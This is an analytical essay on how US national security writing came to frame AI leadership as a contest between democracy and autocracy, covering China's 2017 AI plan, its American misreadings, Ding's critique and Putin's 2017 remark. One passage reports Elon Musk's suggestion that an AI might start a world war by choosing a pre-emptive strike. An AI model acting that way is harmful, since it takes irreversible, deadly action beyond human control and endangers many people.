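# How US national security writing came to treat AI leadership as a contest between democracy and autocracy, 2017–2022

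## What the framing claims, and US talk of an AI race before 2017

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had created in 2018, tied the stakes of AI to the "enduring contest between authoritarian and democratic political systems". This reflected a view that had by then become common among American officials and think tanks, that the contest for leadership in AI will help decide which political system prevails, as well as which state. This democracy-versus-autocracy framing classes states by regime type, meaning the kind of political system they have. It usually recognizes only two types, with the United States representing democracy and China, often joined by Russia, representing autocracy.

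American officials had not always talked about AI this way. In October 2016 the Obama White House published two reports on AI that treated other countries mainly as places where research was going on. Less than five years later, the commission's sentence had become an ordinary thing to say. Particular texts and events led to that change, as did arguments of uneven quality.

### The five claims

The framing combines five claims. Each needs its own evidence, although they appear together so often that they can look like a single argument.

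The power claim is that whoever leads in AI gains a large advantage in power. The second Trump administration based its July 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race", on this idea. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, summarizes it as the belief that the winning country will be far ahead of the rest in wealth, arms and influence. Some AI safety strategists, who work mainly on what governments and laboratories should do about the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, hold a stronger version. They worry that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

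Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in the Good Authority podcast episode *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) that technological leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on a country's ability to spread new technologies. If he is right, the country with the best laboratories may gain less power from AI than one that invents more slowly but uses AI more widely.

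The rivalry claim is that the actors that matter in AI are rival states, above all the United States and China. Even a very strong power claim doesn't establish this, because the contestants could be companies. *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"* (Bode, Ducci and Lee, 2025) quotes an October 2018 speech in which Vice President Mike Pence made the rivalry claim. He said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to control 90 percent of the world's most advanced industries, including AI.

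This kind of rivalry does not require different political systems. In the 1980s, as Bode and colleagues point out, Americans cast Japan and Germany as technological rivals and linked their success to American decline, although both were democracies. Other scholars have found motives for the present rivalry that have little to do with political systems and could also lead two democracies to compete. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compares the official AI narratives of the United States, China and the European Union and suggests that a search for status may drive the competition. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces talk of an AI cold war largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter because it has both military and civilian uses.

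The next two claims bring in regime type. The repression claim is that AI helps autocracies control their own people. The spread claim is that states become more autocratic when they import AI from an autocracy. *Stemming the Flow* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes both claims. It says that many Chinese technology companies perfect their products at home by helping the party-state with oppression and data control, then sell to young authoritarian states and fragile democracies, whose governments can use the products to copy parts of the Chinese model. A government's use of digital tools for censorship, surveillance and political control is usually called digital authoritarianism, or techno-authoritarianism.

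The repression claim does not follow from the rivalry claim, because a rival state could be strong in AI without using it to repress its own citizens. Repression in one country also does not prove that repression will spread to others. A camera system that helps the police in one country may change little in another, because the government there was already repressive or because courts limit how the police may use the images.

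The outcome claim is that leadership in AI will determine whether democracy or autocracy prevails in the world. The NSCAI's sentence is a guarded example, because it ties AI to the contest without saying that AI will decide it. The outcome claim assumes much more than the spread claim. Chinese exports would have to tip many countries toward autocracy, and their effect would have to outweigh that of wars, economic slumps and elections. The exporter would also have to be the leader in AI, which is far from certain, because a state can sell many surveillance cameras without having the best models.

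The claims support different policies. A government that accepts only the power and rivalry claims already has a reason for export controls, whatever it thinks of Chinese censorship. These controls limit the sale of certain goods abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. If the same government wants to choose its technology partners by regime type, it needs a further reason from at least one of the other three claims.

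### From engagement to a contest of systems

Retzmann's *Narratives of competition, competition of narratives?* (2025, *Global Studies Quarterly* 5(2), ksaf036) traces how American and Chinese official language changed from 2000 to 2023. Retzmann's earlier *'Winning the Technology Competition'* (2024) dealt with the US–China AI race.

Retzmann's American sources include the National Security Strategies, the State of the Union addresses, the NSCAI's reports, and the annual reports and hearings of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Retzmann found speeches and press briefings through a keyword search of a database of presidential papers. The Chinese sources are English-language white papers, the Communist Party's reports to its five-yearly congresses, and dispatches from the state news agency Xinhua. Retzmann read all of these as stories, asking what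 world each one describes, who its characters are, how one event leads to the next, and what lesson the teller draws. The method is interpretive and yields no counts. Another reader might well start and end the periods a few years earlier or later, and Retzmann describes the shifts between them as gradual.

During the Bush and Obama presidencies, the United States both competed and engaged with China. Officials were already concerned with regime type. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration welcomed a strong and prosperous China, complained that its leaders had yet to make the basic choices about the character of their state, and predicted that they would come to see freedom as the only source of national greatness. Unlike later writers, officials then expected time and trade to favour democracy. Bode and colleagues call the theory behind this expectation the "capitalist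 peace". It holds that commerce makes states depend on one another, which makes cooperation easier and war less likely, and that membership of international organisations might make China more liberal, perhaps even democratic.

Obama held this position for most of his presidency and described the competition as mainly economic. At a town hall meeting in 2010, he compared worries about China with the worries about Japan in the 1980s, to which American companies had responded by becoming leaner and more inventive. The comparison only works if the difference between China's and Japan's political systems doesn't matter. He had praised China's commitment to science in 2009, and in 2015 the US and China reached an agreement on cyber espionage despite earlier accusations on both sides.

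In 2004 the US–China commission told Congress that it mattered to national security whether China used its growing technical abilities for military purposes or to control what its people could read. A year later it warned that Beijing's control of the internet and the press could damage American diplomacy. The commission also worried about American firms losing ground and about sensitive technology reaching hostile states through China. The repression claim, or something close to it, therefore appeared in official documents well before anyone in Washington was much concerned with AI. But it was one concern among several, and the commission was thinking chiefly about what Chinese censorship meant for the United States.

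Two reports from the Obama White House in October 2016 discussed AI progress in other countries, but neither based its argument on a contest between political systems. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that the government monitor AI milestones in other countries and deepen its engagement with foreign governments, companies and universities. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* noted that the United States no longer led the world in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, and gave this as a reason to invest in research.

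Other parts of the administration were taking a harder tone. Bode and colleagues, who analysed 118 official US documents from January 2009 to March 2024, trace the start of the turn to Obama's second term. The Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon programme, described China and Russia as peer adversaries and aimed to use AI and unmanned systems to counter the weapons with which both countries could keep American forces at a distance. On 2 December 2016 Obama stopped a Chinese state-backed buyer from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German chip firm. It was only the third time in more than 25 years that a president had blocked a foreign investment. These steps depend only on the framing's claims about power and rivalry. The evidence for the Obama years is thin, since only 15 of the 118 documents date from them, against 48 from the first Trump administration and 55 from Biden's.

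Retzmann's next period begins with the 2017 National Security Strategy, in which the Trump administration announced the return of great-power competition. This doctrine, official US policy from that year, treats rivalry with China and Russia as the main problem of national security. The administration rejected the premise of engagement, arguing that trade and membership in international institutions had not turned rivals into benign actors. The last of the three periods, democracy versus autocracy, starts in 2017 or 2018 and reaches full strength under Biden. Because the two periods start at almost the same time, democracy versus autocracy is better understood as an addition to great-power competition than as a later stage.

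For Retzmann, the newer layer explains why technology became central to the rivalry. Once officials described the world as a struggle between systems, they could present technology as a source of autocracy's strength, and stopping China's bid for technological leadership became a way to defend democracy. The story also gave Americans a familiar and flattering role when they were bitterly divided at home. Bode and colleagues give regime type a smaller role. They treat "democracies versus autocracies" as one of several plots, alongside fragile supply chains and the protection of strategic industries, all within a larger story of great-power competition. If they are right, an American official could drop the talk of democracy and still make most of the case for the same policies. Public documents cannot settle the disagreement, because they record how officials justified a policy, which is a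 poor guide to why they adopted it.

### How common race talk already was

Official documents also show little about how often ordinary readers met the idea of an AI race. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure this by looking for what they call the Competition frame (here, the race frame), meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more firms or states. Their earlier paper, *Mainframes* (2020), covered just over 4,000 articles from three outlets between 2012 and 2019, including publications for foreign policy specialists such as *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. The number of articles with the race frame grew over those years, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

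The larger count comes from *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), which searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The paper counted an article as using the race frame if a mention of AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". It also searched for three other ways of writing about AI, with the following totals.

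| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a race | 1,702 | 728 |
| AI as an economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| AI as the end of work | 688 | 301 |
| AI as killer robots | 480 | 96 |

The race frame was the most common of the four, but it appeared in only about 1.4 percent of the articles that mentioned AI. More than 95 percent of the AI articles had none of the four frames, and many of those were plain business news.

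The race frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015 here too, then fell and levelled out. China did not publish its national AI plan until July 2017, so American outlets were describing AI as a race at least two years before the document that Americans later treated as the start of the race. The 728 uses in 2020 made up 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, which implies some 56,000 articles, nearly half the total for all nine years. There must have been far fewer in 2015, so the high share that year does not mean that many articles used the frame. The killer-robot and end-of-work frames also peaked in 2015, which suggests general alarm about AI as much as worry about a foreign rival. Imbrie and colleagues guess that a hardening among foreign policy writers between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to the wider press, but their figures show only the order of events.

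A larger problem is that the count mixes states with firms. AI companies account for 36 percent of the organisations that race articles mention, US government bodies for 17 percent and foreign governments for 1.4 percent. Google is mentioned most often. The biggest source of race language, with 380 of the 1,702 uses, is PR Newswire, a service that distributes press releases. The database doesn't include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*, which published much of the argument about China. The search terms that Imbrie and colleagues list do not concern political systems, so a press release about a "battle for talent" between two software companies could count as much as an article on Washington and Beijing, whether or not either mentioned democracy.

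## China's 2017 AI development plan and how Americans read it

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which it had completed twelve days earlier. By November prominent Americans were citing the plan as proof that the United States was in a technological race with China. Talk of such a race predated the plan. In February The New York Times had reported, in *China Gains on the U.S. in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2017), that the United States no longer had a strategic monopoly on AI. The plan added a date by which the Chinese government itself hoped to lead.

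DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published its *Full Translation* (2017) on 1 August, so English-speaking readers could soon check what others claimed about the plan. The specialists Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo, Graham Webster and Elsa Kania translated the text.

### What the State Council wrote

The plan opens with a survey of China's position. It says that AI "has become a new focus of international competition" and that the major developed countries are already issuing strategies and competing over talent and standards. It concludes that China must plan at the national level, build a "first-mover advantage" and protect its security. These passages make mild versions of the power claim and the rivalry claim, although the plan names no particular rival. The plan gives at least as much space to domestic problems, including slower growth, an ageing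 population and strain on the environment.

The State Council set goals for three dates, each with output figures in renminbi (RMB), the Chinese currency, for a "core" AI industry and for related industries.

| Year | Goal for technology | Core industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
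| 2030 | World-leading levels overall; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

One trillion RMB was then worth about 150 billion dollars.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan said that China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in voice and visual recognition. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lagged in high-end chips, and had a supply of leading researchers "far from meeting demand".

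Under the plan, the state would pay for basic research, create university departments and recruit scientists from abroad, while companies would choose which technologies to pursue. Open source was one of its four basic principles, and the government was to support shared software platforms. Chinese firms were to buy and invest in companies overseas, and foreign firms were welcome to open research centres in China.

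Civil-military integration is one of the plan's six main tasks. It takes up only one paragraph, but American defence planners had good reason to read it closely. The plan calls for research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry to share their results. It also calls for AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", a term that covers war-gaming and simulation.

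### Where the plan touches on political systems

Only a few passages in the plan concern China's form of government. One of its basic principles calls on officials to use "the advantages of the socialist system to concentrate forces to do major undertakings", which implies that China's system is good at organising large projects. If that is true, regime type affects who leads in AI. This is a different claim from the idea that AI leadership decides which regimes survive. The plan also qualifies its claim immediately, because the next principle is that the market should dominate.

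The passages on "social governance" are more troubling. The plan predicted that AI would help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and be "irreplaceable" in maintaining social stability. It called for video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products", and proposed combining AI with blockchain, a shared digital ledger, in a new social credit system to promote trust. The same part of the plan covers food safety, earthquakes, traffic and court records, so officials could carry out much of it without monitoring anyone's opinions. But a system that gives the government early warning of changes in the public mood is political surveillance. The plan is therefore good evidence that Chinese leaders intended to use AI in the way the repression claim describes, though it doesn't show how well the systems worked.

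The plan contains much less to support the claim that China wanted to spread autocracy. The State Council wanted to speed up the use of AI in countries along the "One Belt, One Road", China's programme of overseas investment and construction, and wanted Chinese companies to help write international standards. Both aims appear in passages about business and research cooperation that do not mention exporting a form of government.

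Nothing in the plan supports the outcome claim. The plan presents AI as a means to development, better administration and national strength, and it does not mention democracy as a rival or as something to defeat. The Communist Party was unlikely to announce such an aim in a public document about industrial policy, so the omission does not prove that China lacked it. But Americans who believed China had that aim needed other evidence.

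### The translators disagree

The plan's four translators published a commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on the same day as their translation. The commentary's three parts differ a good deal in their level of alarm.

Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, placed the plan in the tradition of Chinese central planning. The leadership first identifies the main tension of a historical period, which at that time was between the nation's high material needs and its low productivity. Officials then break this tension down into layers of smaller problems, many of which science and technology are supposed to solve. He did not consider the plan a moonshot, because a moonshot has one clear objective. He compared it to a wish list for Santa, with little on how to achieve the wishes beyond spending money, and he thought some phrases were there only to placate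 rival parts of the bureaucracy. He still expected considerable resources to follow. But he called it an error to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, since military modernisation was one goal among many and the officials behind it were mostly concerned with matters such as the cost of health care and transport in large cities.

Triolo, of the Eurasia Group consultancy, and Webster, of Yale Law School, considered who stood to gain from the plan. They thought the Ministry of Science and Technology had helped shape it. The ministry's influence was waning, and it now tied AI to nearly every other science programme it ran. They expected private companies to do most of the work, because those companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They thought Chinese firms might well be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, with or without a government plan.

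They also doubted that a country could "lead" in AI as a whole. A company with unmatched Chinese-language software might have little to sell to speakers of other languages, and much of the best research crosses borders. They treated regime type as important but did not describe a contest that one side must win. They wrote that AI tools could become a new source of power within the party-state if the tools worked as well in government as the planners hoped. Because Beijing's rules for AI would reflect its ideology, they urged the United States and the European Union to write rules that reflected their own values.

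Kania, an independent analyst and CNAS fellow, was the most worried. She thought the plan's detailed agenda and funding made it more than rhetoric, and that China might have the potential to surpass the United States. She stressed the military provisions and read "social governance" in light of existing Chinese police practices, which included using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents. Yet she listed the same weaknesses in chips, talent and original research as the drafters had.

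Much of the disagreement was about how far a government can steer a technology that private companies are building. Kania thought that state funding and the sharing of research between civilians and the military could make a large difference, while Triolo and Webster thought the companies would determine the pace of development. American readers could find both views in the same short commentary, but over the following months Kania's concerns spread much more widely than her colleagues' doubts.

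### From "some technologies" to "better than us"

Eric Schmidt did much to establish how Americans read the plan. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. In a keynote at a CNAS conference on 1 November 2017, he said he had read the Chinese strategy and found it "pretty simple" (*Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). He said the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

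Schmidt's version of the 2020 goal is close to the original. For 2025, the State Council hoped to reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, but Schmidt left out that limit when he said "better than us". For 2030, it hoped to reach world-leading levels and become the primary centre of innovation, which leaves room for other strong countries, unlike Schmidt's word "dominate". He also omitted the gaps in theory, chips and talent, and spoke of targets as if they were forecasts.

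When an audience member asked for his own forecast, he was more cautious. He said the American lead would last about five years, after which the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly", and he found it hard to see how China could pass the United States in that time. By that estimate, China would catch up around 2022, two years later than in his summary of the plan. He also questioned whether an arms race was coming and doubted that limits on exporting AI would work, because the mathematics was widely known and there was no equivalent of fissile material to control.

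When the discussion reached arms control, Geoff Odlum of the State Department overstated Schmidt's summary by saying Schmidt had predicted that China would be ahead by 2020. Schmidt had said only that China would have caught up by then, but he did not correct Odlum in his answer.

Headline writers went further than Schmidt had. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented Schmidt's paraphrase of a Chinese target as his own prediction, although the article mentioned that he disliked the term "arms race". The Washington Examiner announced in its headline that China's military planned to "dominate" AI. Schmidt had said that China would use the technology for both commercial and military purposes, but his remark about dominance was about industries.

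In December Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, began his article *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) with Schmidt's speech. He wrote that China's plan had announced the country would lead the world in AI by 2025, but the State Council had set that goal for 2030.

A Western forecast also seems to have been attributed to the Chinese government. In *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017), a report by the defence news site Breaking Defense, former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work says the Chinese estimated that AI could raise their economic growth by 26 percent by 2030. He was probably referring to a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add 26 percent to China's GDP by that year.

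On 28 November 2017, CNAS published *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report on the Chinese military and AI. Kania took the title from an idea she found among some Chinese military thinkers, that combat may become too fast for human minds to follow. She described an army intent on using AI for drones, intelligence analysis and command, with access to the work of private companies through what she called military-civil fusion. She feared that this army might face fewer legal and ethical constraints than American forces.

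She also acknowledged that China still lagged behind the United States in cutting-edge research and was short of skilled people. The Chinese army's thinking was at an early stage, its officers did not appear to share a settled view, and many of their ideas came from studying American programmes. Her recommendations were firmer than these findings. She argued that because China "may possess the potential" to equal or surpass the United States, the American military must recognise the Chinese army as a true peer competitor. Military planners may reasonably prepare for something that is only possible, but hurried readers are likely to remember the phrase "peer competitor" and miss the qualification.

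The Next Web's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) reported that, according to the analysis, the American lead would vanish in five years. Kania's summary contains no such date, but it matches the figure Schmidt had given four weeks earlier. Some coverage was more careful, such as an NZ Herald article that kept her point that China would struggle to recruit top talent, then quoted Schmidt's confidence that it would succeed.

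### The Sputnik comparison

Schmidt wanted the government to act as it had after 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The United States responded then by founding NASA and spending heavily on science. "This is that moment", he told the conference. He asked for a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians. He said he didn't care whether Americans acted out of fear or out of a wish to lead.

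Others made the same comparison within weeks. Robert Work also spoke of a new "Sputnik moment", as Cohen (2017) reported in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*. Work and Govini, a data analysis company, wrote in a report that the American military could either lead the coming revolution or fall victim to it, according to O'Connor (2017) in *U.S. Is Losing to Russia and China in War for Artificial Intelligence*.

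Booz Allen, a consultancy with large defence contracts, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a related case in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the article's claim that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In June 2018 Booz Allen's chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, called for a national AI strategy to keep ahead of China, according to Consulting.us's *US needs national strategy to combat China's appetite for AI* (2018). The firm stood to gain from such a strategy, so its argument deserves careful checking, though it could still be right.

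The comparison to Sputnik is weak. Sputnik was a working satellite that proved the Soviet Union could do something the United States had not yet done, while the State Council's plan listed capabilities that China did not yet have but hoped to develop. What Chinese companies had already built would have been a better reason for alarm, and Kania did cite their strong results in international image and face recognition contests.

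In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Two professors who had advised on the State Council's plan later described the match as a Sputnik moment for Chinese officials. AlphaGo's victory helped bring about the plan, which the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, then presented as a Sputnik moment for the United States.

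Some writers added a political stake that the plan does not contain. *The Next Space Race Is Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Policy article by the retired general John R. Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain, opened with Lyndon Johnson's warning, given almost sixty years earlier, that whoever won the space race would control the Earth "for purposes of tyranny or for the service of freedom". Allen and Husain applied the warning to AI. Their position is close to the outcome claim, and it came from American memories of the Cold War.

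In *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S.* (2018), the columnist David Ignatius attributed China's speed to its "top-down command economy," which he said was directing its money and best minds into AI. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* went further, calling AI an "existential priority" for China's Communist Party-led autocracy.

Schmidt's own language changed more slowly. In 2017 he talked about research budgets, visas and competitive advantage, and did not mention authoritarian government. By August 2020 he was warning that Chinese leadership in AI could bring "high-tech authoritarianism" to the whole world (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). He still proposed more public money for research as the main remedy.

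### Ding's corrections

In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding published the most thorough reply to the alarm, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. Ding, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had translated many Chinese policy texts. He set out four myths and argued against each (Ding 2018).

Ding found that China's AI planning began before the State Council's 2017 plan. The central government had issued several related plans in 2015 and 2016, and Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out. Ding also disputed the idea that China's AI effort was unified and run from the top. Ministries were fighting over AI policy, as Triolo and Webster had suspected, and the office in charge of carrying out the plan eventually involved 15 agencies. Companies, laboratories and local governments had their own interests. He found a real, though young,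 debate in China about AI ethics and safety, subjects many outsiders thought the Chinese ignored.

The last belief he challenged was that China was winning. To test it, he built an index that averaged four equally weighted factors to estimate each country's share of the world's AI capability.

| Factor | China's share (%) | US share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
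| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Overall index | 17 | 33 |

Ding gave China about half the United States' score and put it ahead only in data. Because many people thought data would decide which country led, he also estimated how much weight it would need for China to match the US score. He put this at over four times the weight of each other factor, though his own figures imply a little over five.

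The index is rough, as Ding himself acknowledged. It measures data by the number of mobile phone users, which is a poor guide to whether the data are useful for training AI. Estimates of talent varied widely. Kania cited LinkedIn figures that gave the United States 17 times as many filled AI positions as China, while Ding used a count from the Chinese company Tencent that gave the United States twice as many experts. Many Chinese engineers do not use LinkedIn, so its figures probably overstate the US lead. Still, both measures put the United States ahead, as did nearly all the other data Ding collected. But China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

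Ding concluded that economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI. He also saw signs that Chinese planners were reacting to the United States. After the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy in 2014, the Chinese military put more money into AI, and some analysts noticed similarities between the State Council's plan and the Obama White House reports of 2016. If so, each government was partly reacting to the other, and American policy could affect what China did next.

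Chinese police were experimenting with extensive surveillance in the far western region of Xinjiang, and he thought AI might one day provide a model of "robust authoritarianism" that appealed to other governments. He presented this as a possibility to watch, along with the possibility that China would contribute to peaceful governance of AI.

### What became of the targets

The output targets are hard to check because the State Council did not define the core industry. An earlier government plan had counted basic research, chips, sensors and fields such as computer vision as core technologies, and had listed smart cars, wearable devices and robots separately. Whether the core industry passed 150 billion RMB in 2020, or 400 billion in 2025, therefore depends a good deal on which companies count as part of it. Ding found an estimate that put China's AI industry at about 15 billion RMB in 2017,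 so the 2020 target implied tenfold growth in three years. The targets also measure sales, not the quality of research.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set more exact goals for 2020 in a December 2017 action plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) lists 96 percent accuracy in speech recognition, a correct recognition rate above 90 percent for faces in complex, moving scenes, and a data-centre AI chip that could perform 128 trillion operations a second. The ministry also wanted smart televisions to take more than 90 percent of the market. These are industrial policy goals, and several concern ordinary consumer goods.

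The State Council's technological goal for 2025 was modest. It wanted China to reach the front rank in some technologies, and in 2017 it already claimed a world lead in voice and visual recognition, so by its own account China had partly met the goal. China did reach the front rank in some technologies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it showed the race was "very competitive".

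Schmidt's stronger prediction, that China would overtake the United States by 2025, did not come true. The shortage of high-end chips that the drafters had admitted in 2017 was still holding Chinese laboratories back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that these laboratories would be unwise to stake everything on ever larger models, partly because they lacked chips and capital. American export controls had made the chip shortage worse by then, so it is not a clear measure of how well China had planned.

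## Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after the Chinese government released its AI plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. American writers on AI and security soon began quoting the remark, and some were still quoting it two years later. It is one of the plainest statements of the power claim. Putin said nothing in it about democracy or autocracy, and he made it as the leader of a country that was far behind in AI.

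### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the Day of Knowledge holiday that opens the Russian school year, Putin gave an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow, that schools across the country could watch by video link. In *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), the state-funded broadcaster RT put the audience at more than a million, with 16,000 schools taking part.

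Much of the lesson was careers advice, but it also had a political purpose, according to *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren* (Sherwin, 2017), a report for the German broadcaster DW. Russia was about to hold regional elections, a presidential election was due in March 2018, and many young people had joined anti-corruption protests that spring. Alexander Baunov of the Carnegie Institute in Moscow told Sherwin that the event was certainly part of Putin's campaign.

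Putin's sentence about AI leadership does not appear in the English transcript of his opening remarks, the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). He named space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science as promising fields but did not mention AI. His theme was competition between countries. He told the pupils that some countries had larger populations than Russia or better technology, and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. He called these countries competitors, not enemies.

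Putin must have spoken about AI later in the event, perhaps while answering the questions that Sherwin reports he took. Most English-speaking readers read his remark in one of two translations, from RT or the Associated Press. Axios mistakenly dated the lesson to 2 September, and the trade site AIwire mistakenly placed it in Moscow, possibly because the Associated Press had filed its story from there.

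### The whole statement

In RT's translation, Putin called AI the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind", and said it brought colossal opportunities as well as threats that were hard to predict. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Associated Press (2017), in *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world*, translated the opening words as "the one who becomes the leader", which means much the same.

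Putin added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the world, as it already shared its nuclear technology. The Moscow Times also quoted him as saying that Russia had to start work at once to avoid waiting "in the back of the line". He predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that the side whose drones lost would have to surrender.

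Read in full, Putin's 2017 statement is closer to a warning about monopoly than to a boast. In May 2019 he combined that warning with his claim about ruling the world. If someone gained a monopoly in AI, he said, "they will rule the world", according to *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. This claim is narrower than the one from 2017, because a country can lead in a technology without having a monopoly on it.

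Putin's offer to share AI technology deserves some suspicion. Russia shares its civilian nuclear technology largely by selling power stations, and a country that is behind has good reason to favor sharing. But readers who saw only the line about ruling the world missed the offer, and could easily think he was planning to dominate AI when he was complaining that others might.

Putin also didn't specify what kind of leader he meant. AIwire's *Putin* (2017) noted the same day that he might have meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. Other outlets took him to mean a country. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* reported that "the country" that mastered AI would rule the world and lead in military might, though neither RT nor the Associated Press had quoted him as saying the part about military might. It was reasonable to assume that he meant states, given his opening remarks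 on competing countries and his prediction about drones, but journalists added the claim about rivalry to his sentence.

### How the remark travelled

On 4 September 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied on Twitter to an article in The Verge. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the article reported Putin as speaking of the "nation" that leads in AI. Musk named China, Russia and "soon all countries" with strong computer science, and called "competition for AI superiority at national level" the most likely cause of a third world war (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III*). In a second tweet he suggested that an AI might start the war itself if it calculated that a pre-emptive strike offered the best chance of victory.

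Musk accepted that AI would matter enormously to national power, but unlike people who wanted their own country to win, he saw the competition itself as the danger. He made no distinction between democracies and autocracies. If he was right, an American lead would not remove the risk of war, and rushing to secure that lead might increase it.

That morning, Fortune published *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017), which noted that some "more excitable outlets" had wrongly reported Putin as announcing that Russia would use AI to take over the world. Meyer compared Putin's warning about monopoly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear that one project might reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, so quickly that its competitors could never catch up. Some AI safety strategists hold this stronger version of the claim about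 power, and here too the leader could be a company.

Other outlets focused on Putin's line about ruling the world. WIRED's *For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) opened with the joke that Russian students had begun their year with "tips on planetary domination". Within days of the lesson, Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war* noted that Putin's more reassuring words about monopoly and sharing had been "lost in the din".

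Bendett's *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (April 2018) cited Putin as saying that the country that masters AI will "get to rule the world". Some observers had taken this as a hint of secret Russian breakthroughs. Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, used publicly available figures to argue against that interpretation.

A month later, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article for the Texas National Security Review, began with the remark and credited Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics". The opening quotation includes Putin's words on AI's opportunities and threats but stops before the passage on monopoly. The article also overstates Putin's role, since American news outlets were describing AI development as a race well before 2017.

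In November 2019, CNAS's *Russia's AI Quest is State-Driven* weakened Putin's remark about ruling the world to one about "global advantage". Such changes in wording are small, but they show how loosely people quoted him.

| Source | Who leads | What the leader gains |
|---|---|---|
| RT, September 2017 | "Whoever" | Becomes "the ruler of the world" |
| Associated Press, September 2017 | "The one" | Will be "the ruler of the world" |
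| Fox Business, September 2017 | "The country" | World rule and military leadership |
| Bendett, April 2018 | The country | Will "get to rule the world" |
| CNAS, November 2019 | "Whoever masters it" | "Global advantage" |

TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* later applied the remark mainly to the United States and China rather than to Russia.

### How far behind Russia was

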